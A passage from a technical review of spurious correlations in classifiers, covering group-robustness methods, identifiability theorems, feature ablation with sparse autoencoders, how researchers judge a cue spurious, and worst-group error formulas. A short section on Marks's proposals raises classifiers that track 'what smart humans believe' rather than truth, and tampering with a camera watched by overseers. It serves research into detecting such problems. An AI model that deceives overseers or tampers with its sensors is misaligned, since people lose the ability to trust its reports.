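| SAGE | None | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |

Most of these figures come from the comparison by Luo and colleagues. The CVaR figures and the Waterbirds results without validation labels come from Liu and colleagues, and the XRM figures come from Pezeshki and colleagues. Small differences between rows mean little because the studies tuned their networks differently.

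The two rows for JTT differ only in whether the researchers chose its settings by worst-group or average accuracy, which changes worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 40.5 points. The 40.6% in the SAGE comparison matches Liu and colleagues' own experiment. The 88.0% average accuracy listed beside it is probably misplaced, since they report that figure for the model tuned with group labels.

Average accuracy is a poor guide because it gives the rare groups almost no weight. JTT raised accuracy on blond men from 47.2% to 81.1%, but they are only about 0.9% of CelebA's training images, so this gain adds about 0.3 points to an average weighted by the groups' shares in training. Overall, average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%, and a developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the better settings. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically led to longer training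 and a weaker penalty on large weights, and reweighting loses its effect under those conditions.

Very few group labels can be enough to avoid this. JTT still reached 82.2% accuracy in the worst group with 993 validation images from CelebA, a twentieth of the original number. A sample of that size would contain about nine blond men.

Methods described as using no group labels may also get information about the groups indirectly. For SAGE, Luo and colleagues took the classifier's training settings from Sagawa and colleagues, whose Waterbirds validation set was balanced by design. Luo and colleagues also conclude that SAGE beats all earlier methods that use no group labels, but their comparison leaves out XRM, which was more accurate on CelebA.

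### Where inspecting features could help

The table has no row for sparse-autoencoder ablation because direct comparisons on these image benchmarks seem to be rare. Some related experiments edit CLIP. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) rewrites an image's features as a sum of concepts, removes those related to the background, and classifies the image by comparing what is left with the phrases "a landbird" and "a waterbird". Its CelebA results would not be comparable with the table's, because it treats eyeglasses as the spurious cue for hair colour and the table uses gender.

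*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the weights of CLIP's last four layers into 4,096 components and describes each with a few concepts. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how strongly each description relates to background or location, and the method removes every component rated 3 or higher. Automating the ratings makes it practical to examine far more components than a person could. But in both studies the researchers had already named the cue, so the experiments do not test whether inspection can reveal an unknown one.

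Discovering the spurious cue matters most when the data contain no counterexamples, because group DRO, subsampling and JTT all need them. SHIFT succeeded on such data in the biography experiment, but so did word deletion once someone had thought of gender as a possible cue.

A developer could also discover spurious cues with less work by listing the words that best separate the two classes of biographies. The list would almost certainly include "she" and "he" as well as "nurse" and "professor", and the developer could then judge which words were relevant, much as the researchers judged Pythia's features. Inspecting features would have a clearer advantage if the cue did not correspond to particular words, for example if all the biographies of one profession came from a website with a more formal style.

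The same applies to images. If a cue occupies a known region, such as a coloured patch beside a skin lesion, a developer can mask it. But a difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-ray machines affects the whole image and may escape notice. Internal features could reveal it if the autoencoder represents it and a person recognises what the feature means. If the hospitals can then supply even a few hundred labelled counterexamples, retraining the last layer is probably safer than ablation, because the developer can also use some of those images to test whether the repair worked.

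## Coloured digits: what the training data alone cannot reveal

Without labelled counterexamples, a developer has to decide on other grounds which cue is spurious. The training data may not be enough to identify it, even if many images have cues that disagree.

Suppose a classifier has to sort handwritten digits into two classes, and every digit is either red or green. Two laboratories supply 1,000 images each. Some labels are wrong, so shape matches the label in 80% of the images from each laboratory. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images from the first laboratory and 70% from the second. Among images from the same laboratory with the same label, shape and colour are independent. The table shows how many images have labels that match shape only, colour only, both or neither.

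| Cues that match the label | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 560 | 1,280 |
| Shape only | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Colour only | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Neither | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Anyone who knows which laboratory each image came from can see that shape is the stable cue. But in the pooled data, each cue matches the label in 1,600 of the 2,000 images. If the roles were swapped, so that colour matched in 80% of the images from both laboratories and shape in 90% from one and 70% from the other, the two middle rows would trade places within each laboratory, but the pooled counts would stay the same. An algorithm that receives only the pooled images and labels therefore cannot distinguish the two situations.

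The choice matters if a third laboratory supplies images in which the unstable cue matches the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that follows shape whenever the cues disagree will be 80% accurate on these images if shape is the stable cue and 10% accurate if colour is. The figures are reversed for a classifier that follows colour. One that picks a cue at random will be 45% accurate in either case. No classifier that follows the cues when they agree can do better than 45% in both cases, because its two accuracies always add up to 90%.

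In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) use the same match rates for graphs, which are sets of linked points that can represent molecules. Their cues are small patterns of links within each graph. They conclude that any learning algorithm must fail in one of the two situations.

### The impossibility theorem

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a more general result. They define the core features as the direct causes of the label, because the relation between a label and its direct causes stays the same when other conditions change. Let Xᵥ be the core features, Xₛ the spurious ones and P(X, Y) the distribution of inputs and labels pooled over all environments. The theorem states that for any such process there is another, with core features X′ᵥ and spurious features X′ₛ, such that

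X′ᵥ ≠ Xᵥ, X′ᵥ ∩ Xₛ ≠ ∅, and both processes produce the same P(X, Y).

The middle condition means that at least one feature is spurious in the first process and core in the second.

The proof relies on the fact that one can build up a joint distribution in any order. With a single core feature,

P(Xᵥ) P(Y | Xᵥ) P(Xₛ | Y, Xᵥ) = P(Xₛ) P(Y | Xₛ) P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ).

The left side describes a process that draws the core feature first, then the label, then the spurious feature. The right side describes one that starts with the spurious feature. For the pooled digits, the second process would pick a colour at random, draw a label that matches it 80% of the time, and then draw a shape with the frequencies found in the data. In this process colour directly causes the label, yet the images and labels have the same distribution as before. If there are several core features, the proof swaps only one of them.

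The theorem does not imply that the two processes are equally plausible. Someone who knows how people label digits would hardly believe that colour determines the label, but P(X, Y) does not contain that knowledge.

The cues do not have to be equally strong, either. Lin and colleagues tested several methods on two versions of the coloured digits. In both, shape matched the label in 75% of the pooled training images and colour matched it in 85%. In the usual version, shape was the stable cue, and colour matched the label in 80% of one environment and 90% of the other. In the reversed version, colour was the stable cue, and shape matched the label in 80% of one environment and 70% of the other. In both versions, the spurious cue matched the label in only 10% of the test images.

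| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Standard training on the core cue alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. It did well on both versions because it received the true environment labels. Environment inference, the method of Creager and colleagues, did about as well as IRM on the usual version but far worse than guessing on the reversed one. Standard training did badly on the usual version and well on the reversed one. Environment inference had favoured shape in both versions, so a researcher who tested only the usual one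 could easily credit it, wrongly, with discovering the spurious cue.

### Information that restores learnability

Developers often have extra information about each example, such as when or where it was recorded. Lin and colleagues call this auxiliary information Z and work out when it can replace environment labels. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that divides the examples into environments using only Z. ZIN searches for the division that most exposes unstable features while training a classifier to avoid them.

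The first condition is that Z must add nothing about the label once the core features are known. The second is that, for every spurious feature, some division based on Z must change how well that feature predicts the label. In symbols,

H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every ρ, and

H(Y | Xₛᵏ) − H(Y | Xₛᵏ, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0 for each spurious feature Xₛᵏ and some ρ,

where H is the uncertainty about the label that remains, measured as entropy. Under some further assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the core features. If either condition fails, some wrong selection scores better.

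In the example with two laboratories, suppose that the date of each image reveals which laboratory made it. Knowing only the colour leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label. Knowing the laboratory as well reduces this to the average of 0.469 and 0.881 bits, which is 0.675. Knowing the shape leaves 0.722 bits, whether or not the laboratory is also known. The date therefore satisfies both conditions, and the difference of 0.047 bits identifies colour as the unstable cue.

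A variable that depends directly on the label violates the first condition. So does giving each training example its own freely chosen weight, because the weights can sort the examples by label. Lin and colleagues cite environment inference, which uses such weights, as an example of this violation.

Their experiments show how much the choice of Z matters. One task was to identify land cover from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with standard training, 62.5% when Z was the local climate and 66.1% when it was the location. They attribute the gap between climate and location to the climate itself being useful for predicting land cover. Environment inference reached 64.8% without any Z, so the extra information gave only a small advantage here.

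In another task, networks had to recognise smiling in CelebA portraits, with gender as the spurious cue. Worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with standard training and 67.3% with ZIN when it used seven other annotations, such as youth and eyeglasses. With only one of these annotations, ZIN did no better than standard training. IRM, which used the gender labels, reached 75.0%. The seven annotations included high cheekbones, which may partly be an effect of smiling, so it's doubtful that the set strictly meets the first condition.

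Chen and colleagues try to do without auxiliary information, since it is often hard to obtain for graphs and it is hard to verify that it is suitable. They assume that the relation between each spurious pattern and the label differs between at least two environments, and that the same cue is stronger in every environment. The second assumption excludes the example with two laboratories, where colour is stronger than shape in one and weaker in the other.

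Chen and colleagues claim that it also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. This seems too strong, because colour is the stronger cue in every environment of both versions of the digits. To choose correctly, an algorithm would also need information about whether the stronger cue is core or spurious. For this, Chen and colleagues' method relies on an assistant model that has to be sensitive to the spurious pattern, and it separates the training graphs by whether that model classifies them correctly.

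### How different the environments must be

Even with environment labels, the environments may be too similar for the core cue to be identified. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study this problem for d-dimensional inputs in which k dimensions carry the core features and the other d − k carry the spurious ones. The aim is to recover the k-dimensional core subspace.

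They first define an invariance gap. One chooses any k-dimensional subspace V, keeps only the part of the input that lies in it, X_V, and compares how this part predicts the label in each pair of environments. The gap is the largest difference found:

I(V) = max over e ≠ e′ of E[KL(Pₑ(Y | X_V) ‖ Pₑ′(Y | X_V))],

where KL is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions and is zero if they are identical. For the digits from two laboratories, the formula gives zero for shape and about 0.15 for colour. The core subspace always has a gap of zero. The criterion identifies it if no other k-dimensional subspace does, which is close to being true by definition, so the useful results are those about when this happens.

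One such result concerns environments that differ only in how strongly the label shifts each spurious feature. Let the vector μₑ hold these strengths for environment e. The differences between the vectors must then cover every spurious direction. Zhou and colleagues collect them in the matrix

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments,

and prove that rank(F) = d − k is sufficient, apart from rare cases in which effects cancel exactly.

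Suppose that colour and stroke thickness are both spurious. Two environments provide only one difference vector, so some combination of colour and thickness always relates to the label in the same way in both. A third environment can expose this combination as spurious. In general, the rank condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments. The Waterbirds network has 2,048 activations (d), so with a single core direction (k = 1) it would need 2,048 environments. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way, but the rank condition cannot then guarantee that the core subspace is identified. If μₑ is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify it.

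The number of examples needed also depends on how much the environments differ. Let γ be roughly the largest shift in the average of any spurious feature between two environments, and m the number of environments. The critical number of examples per environment is

n* = C₀ k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where C₀ is a constant that depends on, among other things, the noise. With fewer than half of n*, no method can guarantee a small error. With more than twice n*, some method achieves an expected squared error of at most C₁k(d − k)/(nmγ²). Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. The result assumes Gaussian data and that every spurious direction shifts by an amount comparable to γ.

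In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features recovered from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%. These experiments normally used 20 features, four of them core, and four environments, whereas the rank condition requires 17 environments. They illustrate why varied environments matter but do not test the theorem under its own conditions.

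The results on Waterbirds are harder to interpret, because the setting with more varied environments also had a weaker background cue. IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86%, but standard training, which ignores environments, also improved, from 68% to 84%. Much of the improvement probably came from the weaker cue.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that finding the core subspace can take impractically long even when the data identify it. They construct cases that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm can, if a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard. They assume this hardness rather than deriving it from established results. Fast methods can work in easier cases, such as when core and spurious features are uncorrelated within every environment.

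### Assumptions that replace shifted data

The repairs for image and text classifiers usually had neither environment labels nor a variable like Z. Each relied on some other assumption to determine which cue to remove.

Just Train Twice, XRM and environment inference assume that a network learns the spurious cue first, or at least relies on it heavily. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar supports this assumption when the spurious cue is simpler than the core one. But the simpler cue can also be the intended one, as in the reversed digits. In the example with two laboratories, a network that follows colour misclassifies 400 pooled images, and shape matches the label in 320 of them. Giving these images more weight pushes the second network towards shape, whether or not shape is the stable cue.

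Clustering methods such as GEORGE assume that counterexamples exist and form their own clusters. Even perfect clusters might not be enough, because the pooled digits contain eight combinations of label, shape and colour, and if all eight get equal weight, neither cue predicts the label. This problem hardly arises on Waterbirds, where the type of bird almost always matches the label, so a developer who trusts the labels can treat any cue that sometimes contradicts them as spurious. That rule fails on the digits because a fifth of the labels are wrong, so both cues sometimes contradict them.

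Retraining the last layer works only if the network already represents the core cue and the retraining data show which cue to prefer. A network trained only on ambiguous data may not represent the core cue, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with cars and trucks.

Ablation requires the core and spurious features to be separable. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing the spurious one leaves the core feature with √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, of its strength. At a similarity of 0.95, only 31% remains. Zhou and colleagues' model avoids this problem by placing the core and spurious parts in perpendicular subspaces. Real networks don't necessarily do this, and Marks and colleagues found that the neurons most useful for recognising gender also helped to recognise the profession.

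SHIFT also depends on a person recognising the cue among the features. Marks and colleagues say it works "even without knowing what those signals are in advance", but the person still has to know what the classifier is for. The person can miss a cue if the autoencoder fails to reconstruct it, or mistake it for the core cue if the two look alike.

### Does SHIFT get help from general text?

The biography classifier trained on fully ambiguous data, which leaves open where SHIFT got the information to separate gender from profession. One possible source is The Pile, the general text used to train the autoencoders, which presumably includes some male nurses and female professors. The commenter who raised this point with Marks expected such passages to supply most of the information, since researchers name a feature by looking at what accompanies its activation.

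Marks thought the ambiguous biographies alone would have worked about as well, and saw no fundamental reason why interpretation should require disambiguating data. He replied that some features respond only to female pronouns, and that researchers could notice this in biographies of female nurses. He conceded that such data could not rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought this hypothesis far-fetched. Similar hypotheses might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

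His reply is convincing for pronouns. A pronoun and the word "nurse" are separate tokens even if they always occur in the same biography, so a person can see which one activates a feature. It would be less convincing for a cue that belongs to a whole text, such as formal style. If every professor's biography were formal and every nurse's informal, a feature for style and a feature for profession could be active in exactly the same biographies.

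The reply also leaves open how much the general text helped to create separate features. The autoencoders in the experiment use directions of length one, and their training penalises the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose two properties always occur together, and each adds a vector of length one to the activations, at right angles to the other. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them could reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training on perfectly ambiguous data would therefore favour one merged feature, and ablating it would also remove the core cue. Including text in which the properties sometimes occur apart makes separate features more likely.

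One could test this by training new autoencoders on the ambiguous biographies alone, interpreting the features from the same biographies, and repeating the ablation. A less drastic test would be to remove passages about male nurses and female professors from the general text. Even the first test would not remove every outside influence, because the language model itself would still have learned from text in which gender and profession vary separately.

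The original experiment followed Marks's rules, which allow general unlabelled text. But if SHIFT depends on text in which the cues appear separately, it may fail on other tasks where the spurious cue accompanies the core cue almost everywhere, including in the language model's training text.

### What has to come from outside the training set

A developer who has no shifted data can repair a classifier only by using knowledge that the pooled inputs and labels do not contain. Standard training reached 80.1% on the reversed digits without such knowledge, but this was luck, because the same procedure reached only 14.5% on the usual version.

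If the cues sometimes disagree in training, the data alone still don't determine which one the network should follow. Environment labels, or a variable that meets Lin and colleagues' conditions, can identify the intended cue if it is also the stable one. They would not help if chest drains accompanied collapsed lungs equally often in every hospital. A correct assumption about the network or the labels can also be enough, such as that the network learns the spurious cue first or that the core cue always agrees with the label.

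If the cues always agree, environment labels are useless, because both cues match every label in every environment. The developer then needs a way to tell the cues apart, such as a model trained on other data, and a reason to prefer one of them. In the biography experiment, general text could help separate "she" from "nurse", but it could not show whether the labels were meant to record gender or profession, which the researchers knew from the task description.

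## Who decides that an internal feature is spurious

A feature that responds to a person's sex can be core in one task and spurious in another. Suppose a hospital and an employer each build a classifier on the same language model. The hospital's classifier estimates the risk of breast cancer from medical notes, and it should use the patient's sex because breast cancer is much more common in women. The employer's classifier scores job applications and should ignore the applicant's sex. The same feature could respond to the word "she" in both kinds of text, and ablating it could change both classifiers' scores by the same amount. These measurements would show that each classifier uses the person's sex, but not whether it should.

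Amazon built a recruiting tool that ranked women's résumés lower because it had learned from résumés mostly from men. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) discusses this case in a survey of how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious.

The statistical definition of a spurious correlation doesn't depend on anyone's purpose: a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. But such a correlation can still be useful. In one of Bell and Wang's examples, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness doesn't affect the tides, but a model could use it to predict them fairly well. Causes are also hard to establish from a fixed training set, because nobody can change one property and see what happens to the other. Of the 287 papers in the survey,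 only 12 used a causal definition.

### Four reasons for rejecting a cue

Bell and Wang developed their categories on 65 papers about spurious correlations and shortcuts, then applied them to another 222. They call the categories pragmatic frames because each is a way of judging a correlation by what it does in practice. A single paper can use several frames.

| Frame | Which correlations a model should use | Papers |
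|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Those relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Generalisability | Those that also hold in new data | 126 (44%) |
| Human-likeness | Those a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| Harmfulness | Those that cause no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |

Relevance depends on how someone has defined the task. One photograph in ImageNet shows an angler posing with a tench, a kind of fish. The dataset's 1,000 labels include "tench" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. With a different list of labels, the angler could be the core cue.

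Judging a cue by whether it generalises requires deciding which new data matter. Every correlation fails in some conceivable dataset, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make them all spurious. A cue might work on photographs from another city but not on those from another continent. Methods that look for features with the same relation to the label in every environment also use this criterion, and their results depend on which environments someone chose to include.

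Researchers treat human perception as the standard when they criticise image networks for recognising animals by fur texture, since people rely more on shape. But Bell and Wang point to evidence that visual perception differs between societies, which makes this standard uncertain. Imitating people can also be the wrong aim, as in medical diagnosis, where developers often hope to do better than doctors.

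Under the harmfulness frame, a correlation can count as spurious even if it is real and stable. For example, online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive than other comments, but a filter that uses this correlation will penalise harmless comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian".

In some cases, all four frames lead to the same verdict. Bell and Wang describe a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to look for a metal token, which technicians place on the patient before taking an X-ray. The token's position and the rate of pneumonia both differed between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with the disease, the correlation may fail at a new hospital, no doctor would use the token for diagnosis, and the resulting errors could harm patients.

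Hiring is less straightforward. If an employer has always preferred men and still does, an applicant's sex will also predict its decisions in new data. Its recruiters use the cue too, knowingly or not. Generalisability and human-likeness therefore give no reason to remove the feature, but relevance and harmfulness do. A developer who measures success only by accuracy on the employer's later decisions could conclude that removing the feature made the classifier worse.

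The survey covers only what researchers write in their papers, which may differ from how they reach their decisions. Bell and Wang acknowledge that there may be other frames. But the examples still show that judging a feature means working out what it responds to and deciding whether a model should use that property for the task. People, language models and automatic rules can all help interpret the feature, but their interpretations don't necessarily settle whether the model should use it.

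### People and language models as judges

In the biography experiment with Pythia, Marks and colleagues found that profession accuracy was the same whether they ablated the 55 features a person had judged irrelevant or 55 selected with balanced data. This is good evidence that the person's choices worked, but weak evidence that both methods chose the same features. Each left 12 of the 67 influential features in place, and those two sets of 12 could have no features in common. With Gemma-2-2B, the selection based on balanced data did somewhat better.

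The balanced data could not have established which cue was spurious either. The researchers ranked features by their contribution to gender accuracy because they had already decided that gender was the unwanted cue. If they had wanted a gender classifier, they could have used the same data to identify and remove the features for profession.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rates how closely each feature relates to each concept on a list, from 0 to 4, and the method then ablates influential features rated unrelated to the wanted concept. The researchers noticed that the model often gave related features a 0. Such mistakes can damage the classifier. If a feature for hospital wards gets a 0 for "nurse", for instance, ablating it removes part of the core cue. They therefore counted any score of 1 or more as related.

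They also revised their instructions to the model after comparing its ratings with their own on 60 examples. They measured the model's moderate agreement with human ratings after these revisions. If they used the same 60 examples, agreement on new features may be lower.

They also scored many autoencoders on how well ablation removed the spurious cue, once with the language model's filter and once without it. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter changes the comparison between autoencoders only moderately. This is useful to someone who wants a fast test of autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the model judged individual features correctly, because a model that approved every feature for ablation would leave the scores unchanged and give a correlation of exactly 1.

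The researchers also chose the task themselves. The language model is asked to rate how strongly a feature relates to gender or to a profession, not to judge whether the classifier should use it. When Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task for Gemma, profession features became the ones to ablate, although their meaning had not changed.

### Stability as an automatic criterion

An automatic rule might remove the need for interpretation. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) look for the circuit that a network uses to recognise a concept, meaning the small set of units that is enough for the task. Existing methods score each unit on a set of examples and keep the highest-scoring ones, so changing a few examples can produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues drop the units whose selection is unstable and argue that these are often the spurious ones.

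For each image class, the procedure starts with 50 examples and deletes each one with probability p = 0.6, which leaves about 20. It then runs an existing circuit-finding method on the remaining images and records which units are selected. It repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions to estimate how often each unit is selected. A unit is "certified in" if it is reliably selected in more than a share τ = 0.95 of runs, and "certified out" if it is reliably left out that often. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the unit stays out of the final circuit.

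This procedure gives a guarantee about changes to the examples. Suppose that someone replaces one of the 50 images. In 60% of the runs, the random deletion removes that image anyway, so the result is the same as before. The share of runs that select a given unit can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points. A unit selected in more than 95% of runs would still be selected in more than 55%, which is a majority. With r changes, the share of unaffected runs is pʳ, and the majority is safe as long as

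τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5.

Solving for the largest whole number r gives

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

which is 1 for these settings. The proof protects only the majority, however. After the change, the unit might fall below the 95% threshold, in which case the method would abstain.

Higher deletion rates protect against more changes. In experiments with the language model GPT-2, the guarantee covered up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts at a deletion probability of 0.99, but each run then used only about one prompt on average.

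In the circuit for digital watches, for example, the units that the method kept responded to watch faces and dials. The units that the ordinary method had included but this one abstained on responded mainly to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with a watch. The certified circuit was 34% smaller than the ordinary one, and its accuracy was 26% higher.

The gain in accuracy is less convincing than it looks, because the test uses only images of the class. Anani and colleagues set all units outside the circuit to zero and measured how often the network still recognised these images. For the watch class, a circuit that labelled everything as a watch would get a perfect score. The pictures of what the units respond to are better evidence that the method dropped hands and wrists, but they cover only a few classes.

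Anani and colleagues do not report a test with a cue that accompanies the label in every example, but their voting rule suggests that such a cue would survive. For example, a unit might score 1 on images with a wrist and 0 on the others, and enter the circuit if its average score is above 0.6. If 30 of the 50 images show a wrist, the average will vary around 0.6 from run to run. The unit will enter the circuit about half the time, so the method will abstain. If all 50 images show a wrist, the average will be 1 in every run, and the method will certify the unit.

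The same reasoning suggests that certification could make the biography classifier worse. In the ambiguous training data, nearly every nurse's biography probably contains "she", while only some contain "RN". A feature for "she" would then be more stable than one for "RN", and the method might keep the gender feature and drop the profession feature. Deleting examples at random cannot separate two cues that agree in every example. It also adds no information, and Lin and colleagues proved that the original data may not determine which cue is the core one.

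### Features with mixed roles

Ablation is simplest when a network has only one task. But a general-purpose language model might have to recognise that a name is usually a woman's without assuming that a nurse is a woman. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, therefore judge whether a feature is spurious separately for each task. Ideally, a demographic feature would keep its effect on the output in tasks where it is relevant and have no effect in others.

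They tested how closely ablation could approach this ideal in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of names or professions and told it to attach a gender or race to each item. They regarded labelling names as legitimate and measured it by accuracy. They regarded labelling professions as stereotyping, and measured it by how far the model's labels P departed from a reference distribution R:

KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c)), summed over the categories c.

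Choosing a reference involves a judgement. For gender and race, Shan and Mueller used equal shares. If a model labels nurses as women 90% of the time, their formula gives a bias of 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the reference were 90% women, the bias would be zero. For another task, in which the model had to state the level of education that goes with each profession, they used actual US labour market figures. Bell and Wang raise the same issue about image generators that draw nurses as women and chief executives as men, since someone has to decide whether a model should represent the world as it is or as it might become.

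Shan and Mueller selected up to 100 autoencoder features in each layer, either by their estimated effect on the output or by their correlation with a demographic label. For gender, ablating the features with the largest effect on labelling names reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and improved accuracy on names by 0.8%. For race, the same procedure reduced stereotyping by 34.2% but also lowered accuracy by 2.1%. Removing these features did little harm to name labelling, the legitimate task, even though they were selected for their effect on it.

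Their explanation is that many of these features respond to formal language and technical terms rather than to explicit mentions of race or gender. The model may associate such language with particular groups. If so, a person looking for gender features would probably have overlooked these, because their top examples would seem to be about style. The approach that worked for pronouns in the biographies could miss this kind of bias.

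Shan and Mueller's results only partly support their conclusion that stereotyping and demographic recognition rely on independent mechanisms, and they describe racial bias as deeply entangled with recognition. Stereotyping by race rose by more than 95% in some tests that ablated only features selected by both methods. Ablating features selected by their correlation with race in the profession task lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and hardly reduced stereotyping. For gender, even the most successful ablation produced almost no change for most professions.

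The education task shows that removing a feature can also remove useful knowledge. Ablating the features with the largest effect on the output increased the measured bias by 75.5%, because the model defaulted to "bachelor's degree" for many professions. Ablating features chosen by correlation reduced the bias by 30.7%. A selection rule that works for one attribute may not be safe for another.

### Truth and what people believe

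With sex or race, people at least know what property they are looking for. But in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (April 2024), Marks doubted that people could tell apart a feature for "true" and one for "true according to smart humans". The developer wants the classifier to use the feature for "true", but the difficulty is knowing which one that is.

None of the judges seems well placed to find out. Balanced data would have to include statements that smart people get wrong, and people may be unable to label those correctly. A language model would work from much the same examples as a person. Certification would probably keep both features, because both would be active on every true statement that people can judge reliably.

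Marks sees some merit in the objection to his method that features are no easier to understand than a model's behaviour. But he considers the biography experiment evidence against it, because the gender features there were easy to recognise.

He proposes interpreting a feature by its role in the network. He and his colleagues had already catalogued thousands of circuits automatically, though he considers the catalogue rough and doubts that all the behaviours in it are real. He suggests testing whether listing all the circuits that contain a feature helps people understand it. For example, a feature for human belief might depend on other features that track who is speaking. A commenter on his post suggested a related warning sign, which is that a classifier uses a feature for how smart the questioner is to choose its answer and not just to word it.

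He also proposes working on problems where the unwanted features are easy to recognise and removing them would greatly reduce the risks from AI. His preferred example is tampering with the camera that watches the diamond in the vault. He considers detecting such tampering a good test of interpretability, and worries that if current tools fail at it, they will struggle to be useful elsewhere.

However, a good classifier might reasonably use even a camera feature as evidence when nobody has tampered with the camera. Finding that a classifier uses the feature would then not be enough to show a problem. Researchers would also have to check whether the classifier still relies on the camera when other sensors indicate tampering.

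## Forecasting errors on unseen data from internal measurements

The gender features in the biography classifier suggested that it would make errors on male nurses, but not how often. Forecasting the error rate requires measuring how strongly the cue and the core feature each affect the classifier's score, and how much the score varies for other reasons.

### A forecast for a linear classifier

Suppose that the two features of the earlier toy bird classifier vary from image to image. The core feature averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The cue feature averages +2 over water and −2 over land. Both vary around these averages independently, following a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The last layer gives them equal weights,

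score = core + cue,

and a positive score means "waterbird".

A waterbird on water has an average score of 1 + 2 = 3, and two of the three points come from the background. Reliance is the share of the score that comes from the spurious feature:

R = vb / (ua + vb),

where u and v are the weights on the core and cue features, and a and b are the sizes of their averages. Here R is 2/3.

Accuracy in a group is Φ(m/s), where m is the group's average score in the direction of the correct label, s is the standard deviation of the score, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the score is the sum of two independent features, each with variance 1, then s = √2.

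| Situation | Average score for a waterbird | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 3 | 1.41 | 98% |
| Cues disagree | −1 | 1.41 | 24% |
| Cue feature set to zero | 1 | 1 | 84% |

After the ablation, accuracy is 84% in all four groups, a gain of 60 points where the cues disagree and a loss of 14 where they agree. The ablation therefore raises average accuracy only if the cues disagree in more than about 19% of the data. If they disagree in 5%, as in the Waterbirds training set, average accuracy falls from 95% to 84%.

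The error rate depends on the noise in the features as well as on reliance. If R is above one half, the average score has the wrong sign wherever the cues disagree, so accuracy there is below 50%. Less noise lowers it further, because the sign of the score then matches the background instead of the bird more often. If the standard deviation of both features were half as large, R would still be 2/3, but accuracy where the cues disagree would be 8% instead of 24%.

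### Splitting the worst-group error in two

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive a similar formula for networks with many activations. They assume that the activations in each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, and that nearly all training examples come from the two groups in which cue and label agree. Let Δc be the difference between the average activations of the two labels on the same background, and Δs the difference between the two backgrounds for the same label. If the last layer's weights w favour the cue as it appeared in training, then

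worst-group error = Φ((w·Δs − w·Δc) / (2√(wᵀΣw))).

The square root is the standard deviation of the score within a group. In the example, w·Δs is 4 and w·Δc is 2, so the error is Φ(0.71), or 76%, which matches the accuracy of 24%.

Park and colleagues write each of the two terms as an alignment multiplied by a magnitude. The alignment measures how closely the weights point along the spurious or the core direction, and the magnitude measures how far apart the groups lie in that direction. Retraining the last layer can change only the alignments, while training the whole network can also change the magnitudes.

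They also work out which weights standard training would choose under these assumptions. In the example, it would give the cue twice the weight of the core feature, which raises R to 80%. Accuracy would rise from 98.3% to 98.7% where the cues agree, but fall from 24% to 9% where they disagree. A developer could hardly see the 0.4-point gain in an ordinary test, even though it comes with a 15-point drop on the rare groups.

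In their experiments, networks whose weights aligned more with the spurious direction had lower worst-group accuracy. Adding the two terms as a penalty to group DRO training raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8% on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time. These results support the direction of the relationship but do not test the error rates the formula gives.

A forecast would also need a different noise estimate from the one in their penalty, which computes Σ from all the activations together and so mixes the differences between groups with the variation within them. If the cues in the example always agreed in training, using this Σ would change the forecast error from 76% to 62%.

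### What the forecast requires

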